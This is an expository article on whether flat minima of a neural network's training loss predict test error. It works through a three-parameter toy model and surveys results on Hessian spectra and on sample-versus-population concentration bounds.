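# Sharpness of minima of the training loss and what it says about test error at finite sample size

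## Training loss, test loss and the curvature at a minimum

A neural network is trained by adjusting its parameters until its average error on a set of training examples is small. The parameters are then at or near a minimum of that error. The minimum is called sharp if the error rises steeply as the parameters move away from it, and flat if the error rises gently. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima do better on examples outside the training set. This idea has led to theorems, training methods and many counterexamples, and it is still disputed.

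Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) point out in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* that, at any fixed parameter setting, the average error on the training sample converges to the expected error on new data as the sample grows. But modern networks often have as many parameters as training examples, or far more, and then the two errors can behave very differently. Curvature is attractive because anyone can measure it without new data.

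### A model with three parameters

Write n for the number of training examples, p for the number of parameters and d for the dimension of the input. Example i is an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and the model's output on it is f(xᵢ; θ), where θ is the vector of parameters. The empirical loss is the average over the sample,

L_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

and the population loss L(θ) is the expected value of ℓ on a fresh example from the same distribution. Outside toy problems nobody can compute L, so practitioners estimate it by the test loss, the average over examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is L − L_n at the trained parameters.

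A toy problem is enough to check most of the formulas by hand. Let the model be f(x) = abx + c, with parameters θ = (a, b, c), so that p = 3 and d = 1. It is a network with two weights in a chain and a bias. Let x be 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let y = 2x + ε, where the noise ε is also 1 or −1 with equal chance. The training set has n = 2 examples, (1, 3) and (−1, −1); the noise happened to be +1 both times. With the squared loss ℓ = ½(f − y)², a little algebra gives

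L_n = ½(ab − 2)² + ½(c − 1)²

L = ½(ab − 2)² + ½c² + ½.

Training can bring L_n to zero, which happens wherever ab = 2 and c = 1. Such a point is called an interpolating minimum because it fits every training example exactly. The population loss there is 1, so the gap between population and training loss is also 1. Half of that comes from noise that no model could predict, and the other half comes from fitting c to the noise in two examples.

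The gradient of L_n is the vector of its p first derivatives, and it is zero at a minimum. The Hessian H is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along them. At the minimum (a, b, c) = (2, 1, 1), the rows of H are (1, 2, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the eigenvalues are 5, 1 and 0. The gradient can also be zero at a point that is not a minimum. At (0, 0, 1) it is zero, but the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and −2, so the loss falls along one eigenvector and the point is a saddle.

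### The flat-minima hypothesis

The usual explanation for why curvature on the sample matters for new data is that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift hardly changes the loss of a model at a flat minimum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) also starts from this picture. It holds exactly in the toy problem, where the population loss is the training loss shifted by one unit along c and raised by ½. The shift alone increases the loss at the training minimum by ½ × (curvature along c) × (distance)², which is ½.

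The relevant curvature here is 1, not 5, because the noise did not displace the surface in the steepest direction. So even in this favorable case, a single number for sharpness may not reflect the curvature relevant to test loss.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better because they take fewer bits to describe. Keskar and colleagues revived the subject in 2016 by linking large training batches to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) state the hypothesis in a form most of the field would accept, which is that minima generalise better when their parameters can be perturbed without raising the training loss much. They distinguish this from the volume hypothesis that gradient descent tends to land in minima that fill a large volume of parameter space. The volume hypothesis concerns the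 training algorithm, and it could be true even if flat minima generalised badly.

"Generalise better" still hides several claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

- Flatness correlates with low test error: across some collection of trained models, the flatter ones tend to do better. The answer may depend on the collection.
- Flatness suffices for low test error. One flat minimum with high test error refutes this, however good the correlation elsewhere.
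- Flatness causes low test error. To test this, someone has to change the sharpness and hold the other influences on test error still.

Andriushchenko and colleagues similarly distinguish a "strong" hypothesis, that sharpness and generalisation are highly correlated in a way that hints at a causal link, from a "weak" one, that the models with the lowest sharpness generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. Recent work shows that one claim about sharpness can hold while another fails. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that pushing networks away from flat regions reliably delays generalisation, while pushing them towards flatter ones does not substantially improve it. That fits a fourth claim, that flatness is necessary for generalisation, which gives little reason to look for ever flatter minima. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025)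 reports sharper solutions in the cases where models generalise better, and synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

### Measuring sharpness

Five measures recur in the literature. The last column gives their values at the toy minimum (2, 1, 1), with ρ = 0.1 where a radius is needed.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | λmax(H) | 5 |
| Trace | sum of all eigenvalues of H | 6 |
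| Determinant | product of all eigenvalues of H | 0 |
| Worst-case rise | maximum of L_n(θ + δ) − L_n(θ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ | 0.026 |
| Average rise | mean of L_n(θ + δ) − L_n(θ), with each coordinate of δ Gaussian, mean 0 and variance ρ² | 0.030 |

For small ρ the two rises are the top eigenvalue and the trace in disguise. Taylor expansion around θ gives

L_n(θ + δ) = L_n(θ) + δᵀ∇L_n(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order in δ.

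At a minimum the gradient term is zero, which leaves ½ δᵀHδ. Write δ in terms of the eigenvectors of H, with coefficients u₁, …, u_p. Then δᵀHδ = Σ λₖuₖ², and the constraint is Σ uₖ² ≤ ρ². The sum is largest when δ has length ρ and lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the worst-case rise is about (ρ²/2)λmax. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (2022) gives this argument. For the average rise, the coordinates of δ are independent with variance ρ², so the cross terms of δᵀHδ average to zero and the diagonal terms average to ρ² trace(H). The average rise is therefore about (ρ²/2) trace(H). In the toy problem the two approximations are 0.025 and 0.030, close to the exact values.

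The average exceeds the worst case because Gaussian noise with variance ρ² per coordinate has a typical length of ρ√p, which is well outside the ball of radius ρ when p is large. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) instead rescale the random direction to length ρ, which divides the small-radius average by p and gives 0.010 here. They also treat a variant that steps along the gradient rather than along the worst direction. Among minimisers, making the rise in loss from this step small favours a small value of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which is a different property from a small λmax.

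The derivation also assumes that the network is at a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that away from a critical point, the gradient term dominates the worst-case rise in loss, which becomes about ρ times the length of the gradient. If training stopped early, worst-case sharpness at a tiny radius therefore measures slope rather than curvature. The average rise avoids this problem because the slope's contribution averages to zero under symmetric noise.

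The determinant of the Hessian is useless as a measure of sharpness if even one eigenvalue is zero, and large networks have many zero eigenvalues. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) lists two ways around this: taking the logarithm of the product of only the k largest eigenvalues, or counting the eigenvalues above a threshold.

None of the five depends only on the function the model computes. The toy model gives the same outputs at (4, ½, 1) as at (2, 1, 1), but λmax is 16.25 at the first point and 5 at the second. This is an instance of the rescaling problem.

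### Why most directions are flat

The zero eigenvalue in the toy problem is no accident. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output f(xᵢ; θ) with respect to the parameters, and rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ the residual. Differentiating the squared loss once gives ∇L_n = (1/n) Σ rᵢgᵢ, and differentiating again gives

H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ; θ).

At an interpolating minimum every residual is zero, so the second sum disappears and

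H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Each matrix gᵢgᵢᵀ has rank one, so H has rank at most n. The curvature along a unit vector v is (1/n) Σ (gᵢ·v)², which is zero whenever v is perpendicular to all n gradients. This condition gives n linear equations in the p components of v, so when p exceeds n, the loss has zero curvature along at least p − n independent directions.

With n = 2 and p = 3, the gradient on example i is (bxᵢ, axᵢ, 1). At (2, 1, 1) the gradients are g₁ = (1, 2, 1) and g₂ = (−1, −2, 1), and half the sum of their outer products is the matrix H above. The vector (2, −1, 0) is perpendicular to both gradients, so it is the direction of zero curvature. The trace of H is the average squared length of the gᵢ, which is 6 here. A small trace therefore means that the outputs on the training examples respond weakly to changes in the parameters.

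The loss can rise along a straight line even if its curvature in that direction is zero. A step of t(2, −1, 0) changes ab from 2 to 2 − 2t² and raises the loss by 2t⁴. The loss stays at zero only along the curve ab = 2, c = 1, which bends. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved more generally that with more parameters than examples, the set of global minima is usually a smooth surface of dimension p − n. For a model with k outputs, the dimension is p − kn (*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, 2020). The rank can fall below n if some of the gradients are linear combinations of others. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) gives conditions under which it is exactly n.

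The identity depends on an exact fit. Slightly away from the minimum, the residuals are nonzero, so the second sum generally is too, and it can have negative eigenvalues. At (2, 1.01, 1), where the loss is only 0.0002, one eigenvalue is about −0.016. The same split holds for other losses, with weights on the terms, as in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020). Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is harder to treat because it never reaches zero at finite weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that after a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs drives both the loss and the measured sharpness towards zero.

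### Curvature in large networks

The Hessian of a network with 28 million parameters has nearly 8 × 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store. The product Hv for a chosen vector v is much easier to compute, since it is the gradient of the single number v·∇L_n. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) report in *PyHessian* that it takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, used exact Hessian-vector products to compute the full matrix for small networks. For networks spread over many processors, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead approximate Hv by computing the gradient at θ + εv and at θ − εv and dividing the difference by 2ε, which takes two gradient passes.

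The standard estimates of λmax and the trace only require multiplying H by vectors. To estimate λmax, we multiply a random vector v by H repeatedly. The component along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value outgrows the rest, so the ratio vᵀHv/‖v‖² approaches that eigenvalue. In the toy problem, starting from (1, 1, 1), the ratio goes from 3.33 to 4.91 to 4.996 in two multiplications. To estimate the trace, we draw a vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and compute zᵀHz, which equals the trace on average. In the toy problem, zᵀHz is 10 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is 6.

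Lanczos iteration gets more information from the same products. It keeps the successive vectors v, Hv, H²v, …, makes them perpendicular to one another, and uses them to compress H into a small matrix with one row per step. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of H, starting with the largest and smallest, and with random starting vectors they also yield an estimate of the whole distribution. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tested the method on a network of 15,910 parameters, small enough to calculate the eigenvalues exactly. The estimated and exact densities, both smoothed, were almost indistinguishable.

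The spectra have a common shape, with most eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained networks of 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clusters of points. At every size, two eigenvalues were well above the rest, and extra parameters only added eigenvalues near zero. Sagun, Evci and colleagues then varied the number of classes. In ReLU networks with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 classes, they counted 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 large eigenvalues, but with tanh units the count did not follow the number of classes. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found roughly one outlier per class in an image classifier with 28 million parameters. The rank bound predicts the large number of eigenvalues near zero. If a network of that size fitted ten outputs exactly on each of 50,000 examples, at least 27.5 million directions would have no curvature.

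The rank bound explains only part of the bulk. Papyan measured the residual term and found that it was never negligible, although Sagun, Evci and colleagues had argued that it fades as training proceeds. Most of the bulk came from this term, while the outliers came from the gᵢgᵢᵀ term.

The bulk of near-zero eigenvalues matters when choosing a measure of sharpness. In a residual network without batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network), Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues very close to zero made up almost half of the sum of all eigenvalues' absolute values. Each was tiny, but there were hundreds of thousands of them. The trace includes them, unlike the top eigenvalue. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection which their network did not fit exactly, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434 and the positive eigenvalues summed to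 0.449. The two nearly cancel in the trace, which would make a curved surface look flat.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on a language model with 150 million parameters, enough to resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. The model had trained on 3 billion tokens, so n was well above p and the rank bound does not force any eigenvalues to be zero. The spectrum still fell steeply. At small and medium batch sizes, it split into a head of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 words in the vocabulary, and a long tail. With the residual term left out, the k-th eigenvalue in the tail shrank roughly as 1/k. At that rate, each tenfold range of k in the tail adds about the same amount to the trace.

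Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in their largest model, which had about 120 billion parameters. They measured the loss on Wikipedia text without knowing what the model had been trained on, so the model may not have been near a minimum of that loss.

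## How closely the sample gradient and Hessian match their population values

The flat-minima argument assumes that the training loss and the population loss have nearly the same shape. In the toy problem the shapes are identical, but only because the two training inputs happened to be 1 and −1. If both had been 1, with the same noise, the Hessian of the training loss at (2, 1, 1) would have had eigenvalues 6, 0 and 0 instead of 5, 1 and 0. With enough data, such chance differences between the two losses become small, and several theorems give the amount needed.

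Because the trained parameters depend on the sample, a useful bound has to hold at all parameter settings at once, including the one where training ends. At a setting θ fixed in advance, the gradient of L_n converges to the gradient of L as n grows, just as the loss does. But training moves θ toward a point where the sample gradient is zero, and the population gradient there may be far from zero. At (2, 1, 1), for example, the gradient of L_n is zero and the gradient of L is (0, 0, 1).

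### A bound for every parameter setting at once

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2017) proves such a bound for parameters in a ball of radius r. H is the Hessian of L_n, as before, and H_pop is the Hessian of L. The theorem rests on three assumptions about the loss ℓ on a single random example.

- The gradient of ℓ is sub-Gaussian with scale τ: for every θ in the ball and every vector u, the mean of exp(u·(∇ℓ − ∇L)) is at most exp(τ²‖u‖²/2). Large deviations are then about as rare as for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation τ.
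- The curvature of ℓ along any unit vector is sub-exponential with scale τ², so its tails may be heavier than Gaussian but must still fall exponentially.
- The Hessian of ℓ is Lipschitz: moving θ by a distance h changes it by at most Jh, where the mean of J grows no faster than a power of p. The population Hessian must also be bounded at some point of the ball.

Then there is a number C such that, if n ≥ Cp log p, the following bounds each hold for all θ in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ:

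‖∇L_n(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖ ≤ τ √(Cp log n / n)

‖H(θ) − H_pop(θ)‖ ≤ τ² √(Cp log n / n).

The size of a matrix here is its operator norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. C depends only logarithmically on r, τ and δ.

For p = 1,000, the factor √(p log n / n) is about 0.34 at n = 100,000 and 0.04 at n = 10 million, so a hundred times as much data makes the bound about eight times smaller. For a network with 28 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the factor is about 78. The theorem does not apply to this network, because n is far below p log p.

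These figures leave out √C, whose value the theorem does not give, so they only show how the bound scales. The Hessian bound can be checked against linear regression. If the inputs have p independent standard Gaussian coordinates, H_pop is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. By random matrix theory, the top eigenvalue of H is close to (1 + √(p/n))². With p = 1,000, that is 1.21 at n = 100,000 and 1.02 at n = 10 million. The errors of 0.21 and 0.02 are a little over half the factors above.

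### Where p and log n come from

The standard proof of such a bound starts at one θ and one unit vector v. The number v·(∇L_n − ∇L) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so the sub-Gaussian assumption gives

P(|v·(∇L_n − ∇L)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/(2τ²)).

We next cover the ball with a finite net of points, so that every θ in the ball lies within h of one of them. In p dimensions this takes at most about (3r/h)^p points. A similar net for the directions v multiplies the count by another constant to the power p. The chance that the bound fails somewhere on the nets is at most the number of points times the chance that it fails at a single point. This chance becomes small once nt²/τ² exceeds a multiple of p log(r/h), so t must be about τ√(p log(r/h)/n).

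The argument must still cover the settings between the points of the net. A bound on the Hessian limits how much the gradient can change over a distance h, and the Lipschitz assumption does the same for the Hessian. If h is a power of 1/n small enough to make these changes negligible, log(r/h) becomes a multiple of log n. So p comes from the number of points needed to fill a p-dimensional ball, and log n comes from their spacing.

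The argument allows for training to end anywhere in the ball. This is very cautious, since gradient descent from a given starting point visits only a small set of parameters. *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity* (2019) notes that uniform convergence breaks down when p is comparable to n, and argues that it is enough to control the empirical loss along the path of gradient descent.

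### An error bar on measured sharpness

Weyl's inequality turns the Hessian bound into a statement about eigenvalues. If we sort the eigenvalues of two symmetric matrices from largest to smallest, the k-th eigenvalues differ by at most the operator norm of the difference between the matrices. So for every k,

|λₖ(H) − λₖ(H_pop)| ≤ τ² √(Cp log n / n).

For k = 1 this is an error bar on the top eigenvalue. It compares the two losses at the same θ, so it applies to the sharpness a practitioner measures at the trained parameters.

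The error bar has the same width for every eigenvalue, so it is much less useful for small ones. In the regression with p = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the sample eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21, although the population eigenvalues are all 1. An error of that size is small relative to an outlier of 50, but it would make the whole bulk of near-zero eigenvalues in a typical network indistinguishable from zero.

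Adding up p error bars gives a very loose bound on the error in the trace, because most of the errors cancel. In the same regression, the trace of H averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

### Matching the critical points

If the gradient and Hessian of L_n are close to those of L everywhere, the two losses should have similar minima and saddles. Mei and colleagues proved this for population losses without flat critical points. Their condition has two parameters, ε and η. Wherever the population gradient is no longer than ε, every eigenvalue of H_pop must be at least η in absolute value, and on the boundary of the ball the gradient must be longer than ε. If n is at least 4Cp log n times the larger of τ²/ε² and τ⁴/η², then with probability at least 1 − δ the critical points of L_n and L match one to one. Matched points have the same number of negative eigenvalues, so minima go with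 minima and saddles with saddles. For somewhat larger n, matched points are at most

(2τ/η) √(Cp log n / n)

apart.

When the sample gradient and Hessian are close to their population values, we can use the population loss to determine the shape of an empirical loss that is hard to study directly. For classifying inputs with a single sigmoid unit and the squared loss, Mei and colleagues first analysed the population loss using only calculus. They then showed that once n exceeds a multiple of d log d, the empirical loss also has only one local minimum in the ball, and gradient descent approaches it exponentially fast from any start in a slightly smaller ball. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians, the empirical loss has two global minima, which differ only in which cluster has which label.

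The factor 1/η means that flat population minima are harder to locate. For example, with one parameter, let L(θ) = ½ηθ² and suppose the finite sample tilts the loss by a slope g, so that L_n(θ) = ½ηθ² − gθ. The minimum of L_n is at θ = g/η, where the population loss is g²/(2η) above its minimum. With g = 0.1 and curvature η = 1, the minimum moves by 0.1 and the excess loss is 0.005. With η = 0.01, it moves by 10 and the excess loss is 0.5.

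The flatter minimum generalises worse here, the opposite of what the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. The results differ because the calculation above fixes the slope of the noise, whereas the usual picture of a shifted loss curve fixes the distance δ by which the minimum moves. With δ fixed, the excess loss is ½ηδ², which is smaller when η is small.

In many models, the curvature and the gradient noise both change. If we multiply the inputs of a one-parameter regression by 10, the curvature increases by a factor of 100 and the gradient noise by a factor of 10, so g²/(2η) does not change. Whether flatness helps therefore depends on how the gradient noise varies with the curvature, which the Hessian alone does not determine.

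The sample size needed also grows as η shrinks. It grows as 1/η² for the matching, and can grow as 1/η⁴ for the bound on the distance if the population loss has large third derivatives. In that case, halving the curvature may require sixteen times as much data. The theorem fails at η = 0.

### Deep networks

Zhou and Feng (2017), in *The Landscape of Deep Learning Algorithms*, extended these results to l-layer networks with linear or sigmoid units and squared loss. They derive the tail bounds from assumptions on the inputs, which they take to be Gaussian in the sigmoid case, and assume little about the gradient and Hessian directly. The rate is still √(p/n) up to logarithmic factors, but the constants depend on the architecture. For linear networks, the gradient bound contains a factor r^(2l−1), where r is an upper bound on the Euclidean norm of each layer's weights, and another factor that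 grows with the widest pair of neighboring layers.

The dependence on r makes the bound useless for deep linear networks of realistic size. A layer that copies 100 numbers has norm 10, so with ten layers r^(2l−1) is 10¹⁹. For sigmoid units the corresponding factor stays below 1 only if r is less than 4. Zhou and Feng take their bounds as a reason to keep weights small and avoid very wide layers. That advice may be good, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because an upper bound can grow with width while the true error does not.

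A more basic difficulty is that the matching theorem excludes minima with flat directions. It covers only non-degenerate critical points, where no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero. In the toy model, the population minima form the flat curve ab = 2, c = 0. The only isolated critical point is the saddle at (0, 0, 0), which corresponds to the saddle of L_n at (0, 0, 1). The theorem therefore matches the saddle but none of the minima. In deeper linear networks, rescaling the layers likewise creates a flat direction at every minimum where the network computes a nonzero function.

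Zhou and Feng acknowledge that points in flat regions cannot be matched one-to-one between the sample and population losses. For these points they rely on the gradient bound, which still guarantees a small population gradient wherever the sample gradient is zero. *Understanding Generalization and Optimization Performance of Deep CNNs* (2018) extends the one-to-one matching to convolutional networks but also excludes flat regions. These theorems are therefore weakest at flat minima, which are of most interest in research on sharpness and test error.

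### Bounds that avoid the parameter count

A covering net makes p unavoidable, but extra structure can replace p with something smaller. Mei and colleagues did this for sparse problems, where only s of the p true parameters are nonzero and training adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. If θ and the unit vector v each have at most s nonzero entries, the sample curvature vᵀHv is within

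τ² √(Cs log(np) / n)

of its population value, once n exceeds a multiple of s log(np). With a million parameters, s = 100 and n = 100,000, the square root without C is 0.16. The version without sparsity would give 10.7. For the sigmoid unit, all stationary points are then close to the true parameters, and a slightly larger sample, of order s log² p, ensures a unique local minimum.

The sparse bound does not cover curvature along vectors with many nonzero entries, and the top eigenvector of a network's Hessian may well be such a vector. The accompanying gradient result also requires the loss to depend on θ through a linear function of θ, as in regression with a single unit.

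Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, instead limit the lengths of the inputs and weights. They multiply each example's gradient by a random sign and ask how long the sum can get under the worst choice of weights. If some choice of weights makes the gradients line up with the random signs, the model can fit noise, and the sample gradient may be far from the population gradient.

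For a smooth loss applied to a linear predictor w·x, the gradient on an example is the input x multiplied by a number. Bounding the gap between the sample and population gradients then reduces to bounding a sum of numbers, which standard tools can do, and the length of Σ εᵢxᵢ, where the εᵢ are random signs. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero, so the mean squared length is Σ‖xᵢ‖². If no input is longer than R, the typical length is at most R√n. Dividing by n gives a gradient error of order R/√n, with no explicit dependence on the dimension.

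If every coordinate of the input has size τ, then R is about τ√d and the error is τ√(d/n), which agrees with the rate of Mei and colleagues. The dimension-free bound improves on that rate when the inputs have bounded length and d is very large. For generalised linear models and robust regression, Foster and colleagues show that about 1/ε² examples bring the population loss within ε of its minimum in any dimension, compared with d/ε from the dimension-dependent analysis. Ignoring constants, the dimension-free count at ε = 0.01 is smaller once d exceeds about 100.

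Foster and colleagues also extend their method to Hessians in an appendix. But an absolute error of 1/√n can be large compared with the eigenvalue. If the inputs have length 1 and are spread evenly over d directions, their covariance matrix has a top eigenvalue of only 1/d, which is smaller than 1/√n until n reaches d².

The dimension-free result fails for a single ReLU. Take the loss max(0, −y w·x), with inputs and weights of length at most 1. Its gradient is −yx on misclassified examples and zero on the others, so it jumps when w·x changes sign. Suppose that d = n + 1, all labels are 1, and the inputs are (e₀ + eᵢ)/√2 for perpendicular unit vectors e₀, e₁, …, e_n. We can make w misclassify any subset of the examples by choosing the signs of its components along e₁, …, e_n. In particular, w can misclassify exactly the examples with a positive random sign, which are about half of them. Their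 inputs all share the same component along e₀, so the random-sign sum has length at least about 0.35n, and its average over the n examples does not shrink as n grows. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that, for every n, some dataset makes the random-sign sum at least of order √(dn), or n if that is smaller.

The gradient error is again independent of dimension under a margin assumption, which requires that only a small fraction of the training inputs lie at a small angle to the decision boundary. If the fraction within a relative margin γ is at most √γ, the gradient error is of order n^(−1/12). This error shrinks very slowly with n, and the factor n^(−1/12) is still 0.32 at n = 1 million.

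### More parameters than examples

When p exceeds n, no proof technique can rescue a general match between the Hessians. At an interpolating minimum of the squared loss, the rank limit leaves H without curvature in at least p − n independent directions. The top n + 1 eigenvectors of H_pop span a space of dimension n + 1. Two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than p must share a nonzero vector, so some unit vector v in this space satisfies vᵀHv = 0. But vᵀH_pop v is at least λₙ₊₁(H_pop), the smallest of the n + 1 eigenvalues. Hence, if that eigenvalue is positive,

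‖H − H_pop‖ ≥ λₙ₊₁(H_pop).

This is a case of the low-rank approximation theorem, by which no matrix of rank n can come closer than that to H_pop.

How much this matters depends on the population spectrum. In the toy problem, two examples reproduced the Hessian exactly, which was possible because the third population eigenvalue is zero. If the eigenvalues fall steeply, the (n + 1)th may be tiny compared with the first. If they fall slowly or not at all, the sample Hessian misses a lot of the population curvature.

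Linear regression with standard Gaussian inputs is the extreme case, since all population eigenvalues equal 1. Let p = d = 4,000 and n = 1,000. Then 3,000 of the sample eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the other 1,000 lie between (√4 − 1)² = 1 and (√4 + 1)² = 9, according to random matrix theory.

| Quantity | Sample | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | about 9 | 1 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0 | 1 |
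| Trace | 4,000 on average, standard deviation about 3 | 4,000 |

The top eigenvalue of the sample Hessian differs from its population value by a factor of nine. The direction in which the training loss is steepest is due to chance in the sample, and on new data the loss is no steeper in that direction than in any other.

The sample trace equals the population trace on average because the trace is a sum, and averaging a sum gives the sum of the averages. The top eigenvalue is the maximum curvature over all directions, and this maximum tends to lie along directions where sampling noise adds curvature. At any θ fixed in advance, its average over samples is therefore at least the population value. In the toy problem at (2, 1, 1), with the noise held at +1, λmax is 5 when the two inputs have opposite signs and 6 when they have the same sign, each with probability ½. Its average is 5.5, compared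 with a population value of 5, while the trace is 6 in both cases.

The bias is much smaller for an eigenvalue that stands out. Suppose one population eigenvalue in the regression is 100 and the rest are still 1. For an outlier λ above 1 + √(p/n), the standard formula gives a sample eigenvalue of about λ + (p/n)λ/(λ − 1), which is about 104 here. So even with four times as many parameters as examples, the sample eigenvalue for a strong outlier can be within a few percent of the population value. When λ is below the threshold, which is 3 here, the top sample eigenvalue stays at about 9 and carries almost no information about the true one.

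Even a perfect estimate of the Hessian would not determine how well the model does on new data. In linear regression the Hessian of L_n is (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which does not depend on θ. Suppose the targets are θ*·x without noise, where θ* has length 1. The population loss is then ½‖θ − θ*‖². The true vector θ* interpolates the training data and has population loss 0. The shortest interpolating vector lacks the part of θ* perpendicular to the training inputs, which accounts for about three quarters of the squared length of θ*, so this vector has a population loss of about 0.375. If we add to it a vector of length 10 perpendicular to θ* and to every training input, the result still interpolates the training data but has a population loss of about 50.4.

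All three solutions have the same Hessian and, because the loss is exactly quadratic, the same worst-case and average rise. Each of the five measures of sharpness therefore takes the same value at all three. The sample and population gradients also differ at the last solution, where the gradient of L_n is zero but the population gradient has length 10.

### Extreme eigenvalues in trained networks

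The Hessian of a network resembles the regression with an outlier more than the one without, since a few large eigenvalues stand far above the rest. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, built a random-matrix model for this case. They treat the Hessian on a small batch of B training examples as the Hessian on the full training set plus a noise matrix. They assume that the full Hessian has low rank and that the entries of the noise matrix are not too dependent. If λ is the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian and σ² measures the noise variance per entry, the top eigenvalue on the batch is approximately

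λ + (p/B) σ²/λ if λ > σ√(p/B), and 2σ√(p/B) otherwise,

when B is much smaller than the training set. Suppose that σ√(p/B) is 5. A true eigenvalue of 10 then appears as 12.5, and one of 2 appears as 10. With four times as many examples, the noise level halves and the eigenvalue of 10 appears as 10.6. Granziol and colleagues note that the same formula relates a sample to the population if the examples are independent draws, with λ now the population eigenvalue.

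They tested the model on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 15 million parameters, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. On batches of 128 images, the largest eigenvalue was well above its value on the full training set, and the model's predictions were within one standard deviation of the measurements. A variant that adds the noise to the output gradients, so the noisy matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, fitted better.

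*Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) uses a similar decomposition, in which the true Hessian has a fixed number of outlier eigenvalues and most of the others are close to zero. The distribution of the noise is fixed except for its scale, which shrinks as the batch grows.

The comparison with the full training set is solid because both sides can be computed. Population values can't be computed directly, so Granziol and colleagues approximated the population by enlarging the dataset up to a hundredfold with random flips and crops of the same images. The extreme eigenvalues fell only slightly, and the spectrum kept its shape. They concluded that the sample Hessian may closely resemble the population Hessian, although Granziol and other co-authors had reached the opposite conclusion in 2018.

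The test is weak because a hundred crops of one photograph are far from equivalent to a hundred new photographs. If the copies of an image have nearly the same Hessian, averaging over them removes little of the noise from having few images. Granziol and colleagues concede that the copies are dependent, but argue that augmentation acts like extra data, citing a rise in test accuracy from 48.8% to 72.1%. That gain shows that the network learned something useful from the copies, but not that their Hessians vary as those of new images would.

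Papyan made a more direct comparison by computing the Hessian on both the training images and the held-out test images at the same trained parameters. The two Hessians differed clearly in magnitude, even though each was an average over its own examples. They also differed in composition. The residual term dominates the bulk on the training data, but on the test data, in a network trained on 50,000 handwritten digits, the term built from output gradients had a bulk closer in size to that of the whole Hessian.

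Sampling noise is probably only part of the explanation. With cross-entropy, examples that the network classifies with near certainty contribute little to the gradient term, and training makes the network more certain on the training images than on new ones. Fitting can therefore change the curvature on the sample relative to the population, even where the sample Hessian would be accurate at fixed parameters. This also limits how well the random-matrix formula describes a trained network, since the formula treats the difference as pure noise.

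### When sample size and dimension grow together

In the regime between n far above p and p far above n, the two are proportional. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025) point out in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* that, under the scaling laws for large AI models, n should be roughly proportional to p. The covering-net bound does not guarantee a close match in this regime, because √(p log n / n) does not shrink as n and p grow.

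Asgari and colleagues count critical points, which are zeros of the gradient. The Kac-Rice formula gives the expected number of zeros of a random Gaussian function in a region, and they use it to bound the expected number of local minima with given properties, such as a certain training loss and distance from the true parameters. If the expected number in a region is exponentially small, then with high probability the region contains no minimum. Sometimes this rules out all but one combination of properties. All local minima then have nearly the same test error, and the method gives the value of that error instead of just a bound.

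For strictly convex losses, Asgari and colleagues prove that this happens and derive the spectrum of the Hessian at the minimum. For non-convex losses, the number of local minima can grow exponentially with n. A large expected number is harder to interpret than a small one, because rare samples with very many minima can dominate the average.

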